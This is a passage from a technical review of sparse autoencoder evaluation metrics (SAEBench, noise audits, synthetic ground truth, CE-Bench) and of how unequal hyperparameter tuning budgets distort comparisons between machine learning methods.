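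Matryoshka SAEs often lost their lead above an L0 of 200, where the ReLU SAE, the oldest design, scored best on probing with one latent. Their lead on SCR also did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think that such a small model represents professions and similar concepts too weakly for these tests. That is plausible, but it means the main result depends on one layer of one model.

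### Scoring the same SAE five times

In May 2026 Chanin, who also co-wrote SAEBench, published an audit of both versions of sparse probing, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and autointerpretability. It leaves out absorption, which diagnoses one specific fault, and unlearning, which needs a chat model.

Chanin first measured noise by repeating every evaluation, not just the single-latent detection test described earlier, five times on one public SAE for Gemma-2-2B.

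The results give a minimum reliable difference for comparing two SAEs. Suppose that two SAEs deserve the same score and a researcher evaluates each of them once. If each score has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between them has a variance of σ² + σ² = 2σ², and so a standard deviation of √2 × σ. With σ known exactly, 95% of such differences would be smaller than 1.96 × √2 × σ. But five runs provide only an estimate, s, and the multiplier has to be larger to allow for the error in it. The t-distribution with 5 − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom gives 2.776 in place of 1.96:

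minimum reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

| Score | Mean | s | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
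| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

On TPP at N = 50, the mean score is 0.094, and two SAEs must differ by at least 0.083 before one run of each can show that one is better. A second SAE would therefore have to score at least 0.177, nearly twice the mean. On sae-probes at k = 1, a difference of 0.004 would be enough, such as 0.767 against 0.763.

A metric can also have a low threshold even when its components are unstable. RAVEL's cause and isolation scores have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but their average varies by only 0.001. The average would vary by about 0.013 if the two scores varied independently, so they must move in opposite directions. This is probably because some runs copy more latents than others, which changes the intended fact more often but also disturbs more of the other facts. The average is steady enough for comparing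 SAEs, but a paper that reports only the cause score would be reporting mostly noise.

Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers the threshold. For S runs per SAE, Chanin gives the formula t × s × √(2/S), where t now has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. The threshold is then 2.27s for three runs and 1.46s for five. The paper's values of 1.6s and 1.0s do not follow from its formula and would make researchers too confident. With the correct figures, five runs reduce the threshold for TPP at N = 50 from 0.083 to about 0.031.

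Researchers cannot safely apply the thresholds to other SAEs, so they need to repeat the runs on their own. Chanin estimates that s varies up to about twofold between the four SAEs in the audit, but the detailed results show a wider range. For SCR at N = 500, s is 0.007 on an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.060 on one for GPT-2 Small.

### Scores during training

The minimum reliable difference accounts only for noise in the scoring. Two SAEs of the same design also differ if training starts from different random weights, so a gap above this minimum may still not be caused by design. Chanin studied this with two sets of newly trained SAEs.

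The first set had two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, which Chanin scored at intervals over 1.5 billion tokens of training. Most metrics improved, but SCR and TPP often got worse. TPP fell for all four SAEs when N, the number of latents ablated, was 50 or more, but rose for all four when N was 10 or less. SCR also fell for all four at N = 50 and above, but at N = 10 it fell only for the BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. The larger decline totals about 0.09 over the whole period, three times the minimum reliable difference in the table.

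Chanin concludes that a metric with this pattern can't be measuring quality, since it would favour a barely trained SAE. This assumes that longer training improves an SAE in every respect. Longer training does improve reconstruction, but the SAE could still separate concepts less cleanly, for example by splitting one latent into several. The decline is a strong reason for caution about SCR and TPP, but determining whether they measure quality would require an independent measure of it.

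The second set tested whether the metrics can separate close variants of one design. Chanin trained four versions of the Matryoshka SAE, with three random seeds for each. The versions differed only in how many nested groups each training step used. For each of 34 scores, Chanin calculated the share of variation that came from the version rather than the seed or the point in training. In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 20% less than once in 1,000 trials.

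Only seven of the 34 scores passed 20%. They were mean squared error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions, the share of latents that ever fire, sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5, and RAVEL's disentanglement score. The first three measure nearly the same thing, so the suite has fewer than seven independent ways of telling these SAEs apart. Which version was best also depended on the score. With every seed, the version with one group had the best mean squared error, while the version with two groups had the best sae-probes score at k = 5.

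For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP at N = 10, each of the three seeds gave a different winner. If winners were random, this would happen 38% of the time, or for about 13 scores, so Chanin treats the result as an illustration and not as separate evidence. The four versions may also be about equally good, in which case even a perfect metric would not separate them. Either way, a researcher who trains each version once and reports the winner on one of these metrics has learned very little about the design.

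### Ground truth from SynthSAEBench

To find out whether a metric is valid, Chanin needed SAEs of known quality. They came from SynthSAEBench, the source of the artificial activations described earlier. For each activation vector, a program by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draws about 34 active features from its list of 16,384, gives each a strength, and adds them up in a space of 768 dimensions:

x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

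Here each d is a feature's direction, each c is its strength (zero if the feature is inactive), and b is a constant vector. Some features are much more common than others, and some tend to occur together. About two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and siblings can't be active together. For instance, "dog" and "bird" both require "animal" but can't both apply to one creature.

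The SAE receives only the sums, but researchers can compare what it learned with the list of true features, using two scores. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well the directions match. It pairs each latent's direction with a different true direction and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. F1 measures how closely a latent's firing matches its feature's activity. If a feature is active on 100 inputs and its latent fires on 80 of those and 40 others, its precision is 80/120 and its recall is 80/100, which gives an F1 of 0.73.

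Chanin trained 35 SAEs on such data, covering five designs at seven values of L0, and built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active. Chanin assumed that the SAEs, which had only 4,096 latents, would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. He used tasks about rarer features as a control, because a good metric should not depend on how well an SAE detects features it has no latents for.

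The table shows the rank correlation between each metric and each of the two measures of true quality, where 1 means that the metric and the measure rank the SAEs identically.

| Metric | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, k = 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features, k = 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
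| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| TPP on rarer features (control), N = 500 | 0.71 | 0.25 |

Sparse probing does reasonably well, but its scores saturate. At k = 16, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 accuracy on single features, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP is unrelated to MCC at N = 10, and at N = 500 it tracks MCC better on the control features than on the features it is meant to test.

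SCR at N = 10 ranks the trained SAEs about as well as sparse probing does, but it ranks a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin built this oracle SAE so that its latents have exactly the right directions and activations. One possible reason for its low rank, which Chanin did not test, is that a perfect SAE needs only one or two ablations to remove an unwanted feature, so the remaining ablations can only remove something else. This would also explain why SCR gives worse SAEs higher scores when N is large.

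These results support Chanin's advice to avoid TPP, and SCR at large N. The evidence against SCR at N = 10 is weaker. Chanin also reports that its correlation with MCC drops from 0.90 to −0.10 when the artificial data changes, but each figure is a rank correlation over only five trained SAEs, which can vary that much by chance.

SynthSAEBench can't show that a metric is accurate on a real model, because its artificial activations are built as sums of fixed directions and nobody knows how far that holds in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a lower-bound test, because an SAE design that fails under such favourable conditions is unlikely to work elsewhere. Success on the benchmark is much weaker evidence of how a design will perform on a real model. The control results, for example, depended on how often features fired. When rarer features were made to fire more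 often, sparse probing on them also began to follow MCC, with correlations of about 0.7. Like autointerpretability, RAVEL can't be tested this way, because it needs a real language model to intervene on.

Even when the true features are known, quality depends on the measure used. As L0 increases, MCC tends to rise or hold steady, while F1 falls for most designs. Chanin accepts a metric if it correlates with either one. This is lenient, because sparse probing with 16 latents passes by correlating with MCC even though its correlation with F1 is slightly negative.

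Most of the Matryoshka result survives the audit. Matryoshka SAEs led on five metrics, of which sparse probing and RAVEL's disentanglement score held up, TPP did not, and absorption was not audited. On the fifth, SCR, Karvonen and colleagues reported leads of 30% to 40% at N = 20, where SCR's correlation with MCC was still positive. Scoring noise would explain a gap of only about 12% at that setting. Matryoshka SAEs also had the best MCC and F1 on SynthSAEBench, but this is weaker support than it looks because the benchmark's family trees are the kind of structure the design was made for.

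### CE-Bench and the question of circularity

Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, propose a cheaper test of interpretability that needs no language-model judge. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of short stories about 1,000 subjects, with each pair describing a subject and its opposite, such as a very powerful computer and a useless device. For each story they average every latent's activation over all the tokens. The contrastive score is the largest difference between the two stories in any single latent. The independence score is the largest amount by which any latent's activation on the pair departs from its average over all pairs. The final score is

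contrastive score + independence score − α × sparsity

where the last term is a penalty based on the SAE's measured sparsity. To set α, they tried several values and kept the one that agreed best with SAEBench's autointerpretability scores on 48 SAEs. Without the penalty the rank correlation was 0.55. It rose to 0.68 with α = 1 and 0.71 with α = 0.25, and they present the last figure as evidence that CE-Bench is reliable.

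This is partly circular, because they chose α to maximise the agreement and then measured the agreement on the same SAEs. Their other 45 SAEs have no SAEBench scores, so those can't serve as a check. Tuning one number on 48 cases probably inflates the result only a little, but 0.55 is the fairer estimate of how far the stories alone reproduce the older scores. They also compared three ways of combining latents on these SAEs and kept the best, so even 0.55 may be slightly high.

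SAEs with a low L0 tend to get better autointerpretability scores, so subtracting a sparsity penalty could improve agreement with those scores without measuring interpretability any better. The correlation for sparsity alone is missing as a baseline, and if it were also around 0.7, the stories would add nothing.

A new metric that agrees with an older one also shares its faults, including the instability of autointerpretability for single latents. Gulko and colleagues did not include Matryoshka SAEs, for which they had no SAEBench scores to compare with. Older metrics disagree most on these SAEs, so a new metric would be most useful there. CE-Bench does give the same score every time, which makes it practical for quick checks during development, as Gulko and colleagues recommend.

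### Testing latents against human labels

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) compares the latents of vision-model SAEs with labels that people have given to images. One of its datasets has photographs of birds with labels for colours, shapes and patterns. For each label, the paper looks for up to three latents that together fire on images with that label. Allowing several latents helps when an SAE has split "striped belly" into one latent for stripes and another for bellies.

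Matched latents may be detecting something that correlates with the label, such as a typical background. To test this, the second step uses an image generator to change one attribute of a bird and keep everything else the same. The score is the change in firing rate for latents matched to the new attribute minus the change for latents matched to the old one. Suppose an edit turns solid bellies into striped ones. If the "striped" latents go from firing on 20% of the images to 70%, and the "solid" latents go from 80% to 50%, the score is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8.

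The two steps can favour different SAEs. For TopK SAEs on the bird images, matching improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, while the score for edited images peaked early and then dropped sharply. The larger dictionaries apparently contained more latents that happened to correlate with a label. On edited photographs of everyday scenes, Matryoshka SAEs scored lower overall than the other designs, the reverse of their result on SAEBench.

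The edited images make this a stronger test than matching alone, and an untrained SAE scored nearly zero, as it should. But the test covers only labelled concepts, and its results come from vision models. A version for language models would need pairs of texts that differ in exactly one respect.

### Atomic units and the most active latents

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object that the existing metrics piled up without any agreement on what an SAE is for. In October 2026 they proposed a goal from which the metrics should follow. Latents should be the basic units of an explanation, with one latent for each concept and one concept for each latent. This leads to five criteria:

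- no two latents duplicate each other
- the latents cover all the concepts
- each latent stands for one concept
- no latent is dead
- few latents are active on any input, so that a person can follow the explanation.

They also object to averaging over latents as if all mattered equally. They measure a latent's dominance by its share of the total activation on an input. If three latents have activations of 6, 3 and 1, the first has a dominance of 0.6. They then group latents by average dominance and test each group separately. In the test, a language model reads a latent's description and three texts on which the latent fires weakly, moderately and strongly, then ranks the texts by how strongly the latent fires. Random guessing would produce the correct order one time in six.

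Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge ordered the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The dominant latents also had more near-duplicates, about 1.64 times as many as the average active latent in a typical SAE. The first difference is small and did not appear in every design, but the choice of latents can still change a ranking. In the least dominant quarter, TopK SAEs beat Gated SAEs by 64.6% to 60.6%. In the most dominant quarter, Gated SAEs won by 60.8% to 59.2%. (The Gated SAEs had a high L0, so this is not a fair comparison of the designs themselves.)

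Unlike SAEBench, the framework gives a reason for including each criterion, but it still needs proxies. Zhang and Wang judge coverage by reconstruction and single concepts by a language model's answers, and both proxies have the weaknesses found in older suites. They also do not say how to choose between an SAE with fewer duplicates and one with better coverage.

### Many metrics and the freedom to choose

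Karvonen and colleagues argue against combining their metrics into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary and users need different things. One of Chanin's experiments supports keeping several metrics. Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder so that every latent kept its activations but received another latent's direction, which would make the SAE useless for steering. The sparse probing score barely changed (from 0.858 to 0.857) and the autointerpretability score stayed at 0.790, because both depend only on when latents fire. RAVEL's disentanglement score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero. A suite reduced to its least noisy probing metric would not have detected the damage.

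A long list of metrics makes it easier to find one on which a new design wins. Suppose a new design is no better than an old one. On any single metric, it still has a 2.5% chance of beating the old one by more than the minimum reliable difference through noise alone. The chance of at least one such win is 18% with eight independent metrics (1 − 0.975⁸) and 58% with 34. Real metrics overlap, which lowers these figures, but differences between training runs raise them. Researchers can also choose the L0, the dictionary size, the model, and the number of latents to probe or ablate. Even the standard setting for SCR is unclear, since Karvonen and colleagues present their main results at N = 20 while Chanin treats N = 10 as standard.

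Choosing metrics and settings after seeing the results can bias a comparison, so a paper should fix them in advance and report the results for all of them, including those where its method loses. A paper can reasonably leave out TPP as unreliable if it would have done the same after its method won on TPP. The intended use should decide which scores count most, with sparse probing needed for detecting a concept and a test that involves the decoder needed for changing a model's behaviour.

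Recent papers use different sets of probing tasks. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (November 2026) still uses the original 35. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) uses the 113 tasks of sae-probes, together with all three RAVEL scores. It sets L0 with a separate pilot run and reports each result as a mean and standard deviation over five training seeds. In one row of its results, the standard deviation for probing with a single latent is 0.004, about four times the scoring noise that Chanin measured for the same metric on a fixed SAE.

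## How tuning budget decides the winner

Researchers usually try several configurations of an interpretability method and report the one with the best score. A method's tuning budget is the number of configurations they tried, plus the compute and human effort used to try them. The method with the larger budget can win a comparison without being better.

### Why the best score rises with the number of tries

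Trying more configurations of a method can raise its best score but never lower it. Extra tries add little for a method whose configurations nearly all score about the same, but a lot for one with a few rare configurations that score much higher.

Take two invented methods whose settings a researcher picks at random. Method A scores anywhere between 0.60 and 0.80 with equal probability. Method B scores 0.65 nine times in ten and 0.85 otherwise. The expected best scores after n trials are

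A: 0.60 + 0.20 × n/(n + 1)

B: 0.85 − 0.20 × 0.9ⁿ

where 0.9ⁿ is the chance that all n trials of B miss the good configurations.

| Trials | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.670 | A |
| 5 | 0.767 | 0.732 | A |
| 10 | 0.782 | 0.780 | A |
| 20 | 0.790 | 0.826 | B |
| 50 | 0.796 | 0.849 | B |

Two papers could compare the same two methods and report opposite winners because one paper gave each method 5 tuning trials and the other gave each method 20.

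In practice nobody knows these distributions, but the scores from an ordinary random search are enough to estimate the curve. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, sort the N scores from lowest (v₁) to highest (v_N) and calculate

expected best of n = Σ v_i × [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ]

The term (i/N)ⁿ is the chance that n random draws from these scores all land among the lowest i. Subtracting the same chance for i − 1 leaves the chance that v_i is the best of the n. With scores of 0.60, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.80 and n = 2, the weights are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the expected best is 0.744. The average score is 0.705, and reporting only the best run would give 0.80.

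The formula assumes independent trials, so it works for random search but not for settings adjusted by hand after each result. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that it also tends to give values that are too low. This happens because the formula can draw the same run twice, which a real search would not do. Averaging over the six pairs of different runs in the example gives 0.757 instead of 0.744. The error matters most when n is close to N, so it could bias a comparison in which one method had far fewer runs than the other. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) adds confidence bands to the curve, which help judge whether two curves really cross.

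Real methods do change rank as the tuning budget grows. Dodge and colleagues trained 50 random configurations each of logistic regression, a very simple classifier, and a convolutional neural network (CNN) to sort sentences into five levels of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than about 10 trials, but the CNN overtook it with more. They also retested a published finding that a classifier does better when its pretrained word representations stay frozen than when they are trained further. The finding held for budgets between about six hours and a day. Further training did better when the budget was ten days, and an older, simpler kind of word representation beat both when it was less than two hours.

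Readers can also use the curve to estimate a tuning budget that a paper didn't report. For one paper that introduced a new model, Dodge and colleagues estimated that it would take about 2 random trials to reach the simplest baseline's reported accuracy and about 20 to reach the new model's. With a large budget, all the models, including the baselines, scored substantially higher than the paper had reported.

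### Gains that shrank under equal tuning

From 2017 to 2020, several groups retuned whole families of methods and found that much of the reported progress had come from tuning.

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared three networks for predicting the next word: the LSTM, which dates from 1997, and two new designs, the Recurrent Highway Network (RHN) and NAS, which was found by automated search. An automatic tuner adjusted the learning rate, several kinds of regularisation (which limits overfitting) and the division of parameters between parts of the network. It needed about 1,500 trials for a typical LSTM. The table gives perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text.

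| Network | Published, 24 to 28 million parameters | Retuned, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last to first. Melis and colleagues estimate that a gap of 1.0 is robust in this setting, so the LSTM's lead over the RHN is much larger than noise would explain. They think the RHN improved less because its developers had already tuned it more, and they call this extra tuning nearly unavoidable when people develop a new model.

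Reusing settings tuned on another dataset could also have changed the ranking. On Wikitext-2, a somewhat larger dataset, an LSTM with settings tuned for the Penn Treebank scored 76.3, slightly worse than the RHN's 75.6. Tuning the LSTM on Wikitext-2 improved its score to 65.9. On a third dataset, the two networks were practically tied. The study therefore supports the claim that the RHN had no real advantage more strongly than the claim that the LSTM is always better.

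In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images by trying to fool a second network. They gave each GAN 100 random configurations on four image datasets. They concluded that most of the GANs reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that a "bad" GAN with a large budget can beat a "good" one with a small budget.

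Their results support the point about budgets better than the point about similarity, because equal tuning removed many claimed differences but did not make the methods equal. On a dataset of faces, the seven GANs' best configurations had Fréchet Inception Distances ranging from 30.0 to 65.6, where lower is better. One newer design, the Wasserstein GAN, also had a better average than the original non-saturating GAN on all four datasets, though on one of them the averages were close, at 6.7 and 6.8.

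The largest correction came in metric learning, which trains a network to place images of the same class close together. Papers had reported that new training losses more than doubled the performance of the contrastive loss from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tuned 14 methods with 50 rounds of automatic search each, judged every round by cross-validation, and then trained each method's best configuration ten times. On photographs of birds, the contrastive loss scored 68.1% on one of two accuracy measures, the highest of all 14 methods. On cars and shop products, the best newer losses beat the contrastive loss by three to four percentage points.

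"A Metric Learning Reality Check" traced the inflated gains to poor baselines that later papers had copied. An early implementation of the triplet loss, another old method, used a margin of 1, where the best value is usually about 0.1, and only a small fraction of the image combinations in each batch. Most later papers cited the resulting low scores instead of running the baseline themselves. Some also gave their own method a better starting network. One widely cited paper used ResNet50, which scored 48.7% on the bird dataset before any metric learning, while its competitors used GoogleNet, which scored 41.1%.

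Musgrave and colleagues had to use the same values for some settings across all methods, and their choice of values also affected the results. They used batches of 32 images, at which size FastAP was one of the weakest methods. With batches of 256, it caught up with the rest.

### Tuning without labels

Researchers in those three fields could tell a good run from a bad one, but SAE developers often can't. The closest precedent for their situation is work on disentanglement, where researchers tried to train a network on unlabelled images so that each number in its internal representation tracks one factor, such as an object's shape, size or colour. The training loss doesn't measure whether this has happened, just as an SAE's loss doesn't measure whether latents match features.

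In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) trained over 12,000 models, combining six methods, six regularisation strengths per method, 50 random seeds and seven datasets with known true factors. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and method and strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the seed, and a bad setting with a lucky seed often beat a good setting with an unlucky one.

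Reconstruction error and other scores that need no labels didn't reliably predict disentanglement, so they weren't a dependable way to choose good runs without the true factors. Copying settings from a dataset with labels helped only a little. A model with the setting that had scored best for one seed did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time on the same dataset and metric, but only 59.3% of the time on a different dataset and 54.9% when the metric changed too.

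Locatello and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't tune unsupervised methods on scores that need labels, because a user without labels couldn't repeat the choice. Reporting that one of many configurations did well shows only that a good model exists. The same problem arises when a developer chooses an SAE's L0 and dictionary size using SAEBench's labelled tasks. A comparison with probes should count the labels used for that choice, even though the SAE was trained without any.

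They also prove that learning disentangled representations without labels is impossible unless the method makes assumptions that suit the data. For any representation that separates the factors, there is another that mixes them completely and fits the images equally well. The proof does not rule out SAEs, which assume that few features are active at once. But it makes the choice of λ or k more important, because that setting determines how strongly the SAE applies this assumption. Reconstruction error is a poor guide to that choice, since it can favour a wrong dictionary when L0 is too low.

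### Retuned baselines in 2025 and 2026

Tuning is still a problem in comparisons of optimizers, the algorithms that update a network's weights during training. Many papers have reported optimizers that need 1.4 to 2 times less training than AdamW, the standard choice for language models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately, changing one setting at a time until no change lowered the loss noticeably. It measured speed-up as the data AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the data the other optimizer used.

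No alternative optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the fastest was only about 1.1 times as fast. Several earlier papers took AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Tuning just the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, which is enough to account for all of one claimed twofold gain.

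Giving every optimizer the same settings would not have been fair either. The best weight decay, which controls how strongly training shrinks the weights, was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion.

Careful tuning did not settle every ranking. Wen and colleagues ranked the optimizer Muon above Mars, but another benchmark from the same period, also carefully tuned, found the reverse. Wen's team thinks the main reason is batch size, since the other team's most thoroughly tuned experiments used much smaller batches, which may have suited its hardware.

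*Tune the Baseline First* (2026) gives a simple way to report how much of a gain comes from tuning. It measures the gap between a new method and its baseline at default settings and again after tuning both, then divides the second gap by the first to get a ratio called survival. If a new SAE design beats an old one by 0.020 at default settings and by 0.005 after tuning, survival is 25%. The paper applies this to a change in how Muon handles weight decay and finds that most of the gain disappears with tuning. The small remaining advantage grows with model size, so low survival on a small model doesn't show that an idea is worthless.

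Retuning one baseline is not enough to produce a ranking, however. For each dataset, *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026) separately tuned one network that predicts physical simulations. The tuned network beat both published baselines of its type on 15 of 17 tasks, sometimes with an error 10 to 100 times smaller. But the convolutional networks had received little tuning, so the paper does not conclude which type is better.

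Settings can matter even after training has finished. Temperature, for example, sets how randomly a language model chooses its words. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the temperature moved accuracy on maths problems by up to 15%. Using the best sampling settings for each model, they retested several small models that developers had trained further with reinforcement learning.

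On a 2024 competition with 30 problems, the original model averaged 28.7% over ten runs. Three models from the Open-RS project, which had reported gains of 10 to 15%, averaged between 28.9% and 31.3%, and these differences from the original were not statistically significant. Another model, DeepScaleR, improved to 37.0% and kept its lead on the 2025 competition. Reinforcement learning also gave significant gains when it started from more basic models, so the correction applies only to particular claims about reinforcement learning.

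### Who tunes what in interpretability

These studies come from other parts of machine learning, so applying their findings to interpretability is an inference. But the conditions are similar, because interpretability methods also have many settings, and different people choose them for different purposes.

| Method | Main settings | Who usually chooses them | Usual basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
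| SAE | λ or k, dictionary size, learning rate, amount of training data | The SAE's developers, before release | Reconstruction and L0 |
| Probe | Layer, regularisation, how to combine tokens | Whoever runs the comparison | Accuracy on labelled examples |
| Steering | Layer, strength α, token positions, examples used to build v | Whoever runs the comparison | Change in the model's output |
| Circuit discovery | Circuit size or cut-off, ablation value, number of examples | The method's developers or the benchmark | Faithfulness |
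| Latent descriptions | Explainer, judge, choice of passages | The developers of the scoring software | Autointerpretability score |

When a paper compares a released SAE with a probe at detecting some property, the researchers usually tune the probe for that property. The SAE's developers tuned it for reconstruction without knowing the task, so the comparison favours the probe. A paper that introduces a new SAE design can instead favour that design if the researchers tune it but copy the settings of older ones.

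The benefit of tuning is also hard to predict. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method, related to steering, that changes activations to stop a model from revealing certain information. The paper searched over settings including the layer, the strength and the threshold at which the intervention switches on. On an eight-billion-parameter model, tuning raised the average score from 0.58 to 0.64 on one test but only from 0.58 to 0.59 on another. On two smaller models, the default settings did as well as the tuned ones or better. The main results use the defaults, which makes them easier to compare with methods that were not tuned this way.

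Steering methods take little compute to tune because evaluating each candidate setting requires only forward passes. Trying another dictionary size for an SAE means training another SAE, so with the same compute a researcher can try far more steering strengths than SAE designs.

### What an equal budget means

The simplest rule is to give each method the same number of trials. This is easy to check, but it ignores how much compute each trial takes. In the sentiment experiment, training took about 1.6 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the CNN, so all 50 runs of logistic regression took about as long as two runs of the CNN. When models differ in size, *Show Your Work with Confidence* recommends multiplying the number of trials by the average compute per trial.

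Equal compute is hard to define and can put slow methods at a disadvantage. The logistic regression ran on an ordinary processor and the CNN on a graphics card, so the ratio of their compute use is different in seconds than in money or energy. A slow method can also do worse for reasons unrelated to its settings. In MIB, exact edge patching ran on fewer examples, which may have hurt its results. Such a result is fair for a user with the same limited compute, but it doesn't show which method would find the better circuit with unlimited time.

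Human effort is the hardest to equalize because much of it happened before the comparison began. Developers may have spent months learning which settings suit their method, which narrows their search. In the example with methods A and B, if someone already knows which half of B's search range contains the good configurations, searching only that half doubles the chance of scoring 0.85 in one trial to one in five. B's expected best after five trials then rises from 0.732 to 0.784, which beats A's 0.767, although the number of trials is equal and neither method has changed.

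Dodge and colleagues doubt that there is any simple way to make a comparison fair when results depend on tuning. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) shows that the search range can change the ranking. When the search covered only the initial learning rate, two of the four optimizers did worse than the others, which matched an earlier result. When it also covered momentum and a small numerical constant, all four reached nearly the same error. Giving each optimizer the same number of trials in the narrow range would have looked fair but produced a misleading ranking.

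A method with more settings needs more trials to cover their range. Lucic and colleagues accept this disadvantage as fair because anyone who uses the method will face it. That is reasonable when choosing a tool, but less so when judging whether an idea is sound, since later work may find good defaults.

A comparison with unequal tuning budgets is still informative if the method with the smaller budget wins. Dodge and colleagues point out that giving that method more trials wouldn't reverse the result. For example, if a probe with default settings clearly beats the best of 20 SAEs, the difference in budget can't explain its win. If the best of 20 SAEs beats the default probe, the cause could be the method or the budget.

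Readers can apply this rule only if papers report their tuning budgets. In a sample of 50 language-processing papers from 2018, Dodge and colleagues found that 74% reported at least some of the winning settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the range searched.

### Charging for a released SAE

Many researchers use SAEs that someone else has trained and published. They don't have to train the SAE, but they need a little compute and some labelled examples to train a probe. Whether a comparison should count the SAE's training depends on who will use the result.

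A team that studies a public model with published SAEs should count only its own costs, because the SAE training is already paid for and using a probe instead wouldn't recover that money. A company with a private model has no published SAE, so it has to count the full cost of training one, and probably of training another when the model changes.

A third possibility is to divide the training compute among the tasks that use the SAE. Training that takes 100 GPU-hours would add 100 GPU-hours to a single task, or 0.1 to each of 1,000 tasks. An SAE is meant to be reused, so counting all of the training against one experiment is too harsh, but the number of future uses is a guess. Reporting the compute per task with and without training would let readers use the figure that fits their situation.

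Choosing among pretrained SAEs is a form of tuning, even if the researcher trains nothing. Published collections often contain SAEs for many layers, dictionary sizes and values of L0. A researcher who tests 20 of them on labelled examples and keeps the best has run 20 trials, so the probe should get a comparable search over layers and regularisation. Both methods should also receive the same labelled examples, whether these are used to train the probe, pick an SAE latent or choose settings.

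### Selecting on the test data

The usual safeguard is to divide the data into three parts. Researchers train on the first, choose settings on the second (the validation data) and use the third (the test data) once, for the final score. If they choose settings on the test data, the reported score is partly due to luck that won't repeat.

The size of this luck depends on how noisy the metric is. When Chanin repeatedly scored one SAE on TPP with 50 latents ablated, the scores had a mean of 0.094 and a standard deviation of 0.021. Keeping the best of 20 such scores would give an expected result of about 0.133, assuming normally distributed noise. Keeping the best of 20 equally good configurations inflates the result in the same way.

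Musgrave and colleagues found that most metric learning papers used no validation data and reported the highest test accuracy seen during training. Even the large GAN study chose its best models by comparing their output with test images. It then retrained the best configurations with 50 new seeds, which removes the luck of a single run but still uses the same test images.

Tuning on test data may harm rankings less than scores. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, deliberately tuned models on the test data of two image or signal datasets and three language tasks. This biased the scores upwards, but the order of the models stayed essentially the same, and in many cases the search chose the same model as a search on validation data.

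The result applies when researchers tune every model on the test data in the same way, so that all gain about equally. It doesn't apply when they tune only the new method this way, or when one method gets many more trials. Tuning on very small test sets is also riskier. Some of the reasoning models that Hochlehnert and colleagues retested had improved on the 30 problems from 2024 but not significantly on those from 2025, which suggests that their developers had fitted them to the older set.

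Interpretability papers have similar weaknesses, as with the settings of the certified circuits and CE-Bench's sparsity penalty.

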